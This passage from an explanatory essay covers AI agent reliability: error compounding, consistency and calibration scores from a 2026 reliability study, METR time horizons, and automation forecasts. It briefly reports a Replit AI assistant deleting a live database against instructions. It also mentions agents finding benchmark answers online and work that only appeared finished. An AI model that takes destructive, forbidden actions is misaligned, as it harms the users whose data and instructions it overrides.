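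Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions reasoning models from 2025 could do in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula, GPT-5 would be right on 99.99 percent of steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 99.8 percent. Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where a model must also decide what to do next. The researchers regard success on their task as necessary for long jobs but not sufficient.

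Self-correction can help as much as a tenfold cut in the error rate. If a model with 99 percent accuracy per step catches and fixes nine out of ten errors, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 100 steps without one rises from 37 to 90 percent. But this works only if the model can undo its mistakes. An AI assistant made by Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and noticing such a mistake afterwards is not enough to reverse it.

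Mistakes also tend to cluster. If a model makes one mistake per 100-step job on average, and the mistakes fall independently, about 37 percent of jobs will be free of them. If the error rate per step is the same but all the mistakes fall on a tenth of the jobs, 90 percent will be free of them.

Repeating a task helps less when an agent tends to fail on the same tasks each time. If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and its failures are independent, taking the majority result of three runs raises the rate to about 97 percent. If it fails on the same tasks every time, the rate stays at 90 percent. METR found a mixture of the two when it tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

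### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

A company that wants to use an agent needs to know whether it behaves consistently and whether it gives any sign when it is about to fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and file handling, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded instructions, altered data formats and made tools fail some of the time, then had each agent rate its confidence in its result.

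The consistency score was (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of attempts at a task that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. The last score is low because, at that success rate, a customer's refund would depend largely on luck.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the customer service tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence was closer to their success rate. Consistency improved little, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task. Most agents handled tool failures well, but rewording an instruction without changing its meaning lowered the accuracy of several models on GAIA.

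Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online scoreboard, lists each agent's scores. The last column of the table below shows how often an agent was more confident in a randomly chosen success than in a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.50.

| Agent | Accuracy | Consistency of outcome | Match between average confidence and success | Telling successes from failures |
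|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall reliability | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Highest accuracy | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Lowest consistency | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Lowest accuracy | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The most accurate agent was hardly better than chance at telling which of its own attempts had succeeded. A strong modern system therefore shows McCarthy's second mark of brittleness. A user could learn that the agent was right about four times in five, but would get almost no warning when it was wrong. The agent with the highest reliability was slightly less accurate but much better at recognizing its own successes and failures, so this weakness is not inevitable.

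The gap between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how the study measures them. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency because it failed nearly every time, so a model can become less consistent as it improves from almost always failing to sometimes succeeding. Many weak agents also scored close to the maximum for coping with faults and altered formats, so these scores, which make up much of one third of the overall index, had little room to rise.

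The first draft of the study also mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task without five identical outcomes. Rabanser and colleagues corrected this and stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers online. After these changes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. The study does not include the flagship models of autumn 2026.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *New Paper* that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy gets high enough, since people may tolerate unpredictable failures 1 percent of the time. But they argue that agents working alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 percent, and they do not think present agents are on track for that. They leave open whether general methods such as reinforcement learning will improve every aspect of reliability or whether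 each aspect will need painstaking work of its own. The question about XCON was similar, but it concerned individual errors rather than aspects of reliability.

Language models can be widely used at their present error rates where somebody reviews the result. Coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes, much as DEC kept using XCON while supervisors in its factories caught bad orders. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be a useful assistant, but it would be a poor replacement for the person who checks its work.

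### Two horizons for the same model

METR's figures express the difference between capability and dependability in hours. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and uses those times as the task lengths. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of a task. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80 percent.

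The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports the model's 50 percent and 80 percent horizons on METR's original set of tasks. For Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026, Marcus discusses the 50 percent horizon in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and Naam gives the 80 percent horizon in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
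|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 to 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h | 4 to 1 |

METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a typical ratio of about 5 to 1 between the length of tasks that models complete 50% of the time and the length of those they complete 80% of the time. If failures came only from independent errors at a constant rate, the ratio would be 3.1 to 1. A larger ratio suggests that models also fail on some fairly short tasks for reasons other than length, as one would expect of a brittle system.

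The figures are too rough to show whether the ratio is shrinking. METR gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5. For its successor, Opus 4.6, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites an interval of 5 to 66 hours. *How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 made their progress. As models solved most of the tasks, the results also became more sensitive to METR's method. METR (2026) reports that correcting a modelling mistake lowered recent 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on the tasks it used for Mythos Preview.

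METR says that the trends in its 50 and 80 percent horizons are very similar, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. But it reads both horizons from one curve with only two adjustable parameters, so they are not independent measurements. If a model begins to solve some very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the 80 percent horizon can fall even though the model does no worse on short tasks. This may partly explain why Opus 4.5 did so well at 50 percent but no better than older models at 80 percent.

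Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate doesn't measure reliable performance and that nobody has data at 95 or 99 percent. METR agrees in a note that some jobs are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time. Extending the Mythos Preview curve to 99 percent would give a horizon of about ten minutes, but there is no good reason to trust the curve that far. METR estimates that a proper measurement would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, almost none of them with grading errors.

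A time horizon describes how difficult a task is for a person with little background, such as a new employee, not how long a model can work alone. METR's tasks also have clear goals that a program can check. In its research, models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic test.

Naam, a critic of forecasts of fast progress, therefore prefers records of real work. From data that Google and OpenAI published in 2026, he calculates that their internal agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of this difference comes from how task length is measured, because an expert who knows a project may finish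 in minutes what takes METR's testers hours. METR's staff had estimated that effect at up to tenfold, so it doesn't explain the whole difference.

Agents at OpenAI are improving at long tasks. From March to October 2026, the share they completed without help rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Some work that appeared finished still contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

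### A delay or a later date

If horizons at every level of reliability double at the same pace, the gap between them only delays automation. METR's original study found a doubling time of about seven months, and later estimates put it at about four. If a model's 50 percent horizon is five times its 80 percent horizon, the 80 percent horizon needs 2.3 doublings, or 9 to 16 months, to reach the present 50 percent horizon. Naam's 33-fold gap at OpenAI amounts to five doublings, or 20 to 35 months. Proponents can therefore accept nearly all the evidence of unreliability and push their forecasts back by one to three years.

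Naam accepts this arithmetic but denies that horizons for real work grow as fast as benchmark horizons. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If benchmark horizons doubled every four months and horizons for real work every eight, a 33-fold gap would become a 132-fold gap in 16 months, so no fixed correction to a forecast would be enough. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a lasting difference, especially since the same company's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months.

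Rabanser and colleagues give another reason to expect a long delay. They think that moving from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability will be about as hard as moving from 90 to 99. METR's trend has the same mathematical form, though it sounds more optimistic. Under the formula for independent errors, a tenfold longer horizon requires a tenfold lower error rate. If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, each tenfold reduction in errors therefore takes equally long, between 13 and 23 months at the two rates above. The two sides could still disagree about how many months each step takes.

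Forecasts are very sensitive to such assumptions. METR's note cites a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which one parameter determines how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. Changing that parameter alone can move the predicted arrival of an AI that fully automates programming from 2028 to 2050.
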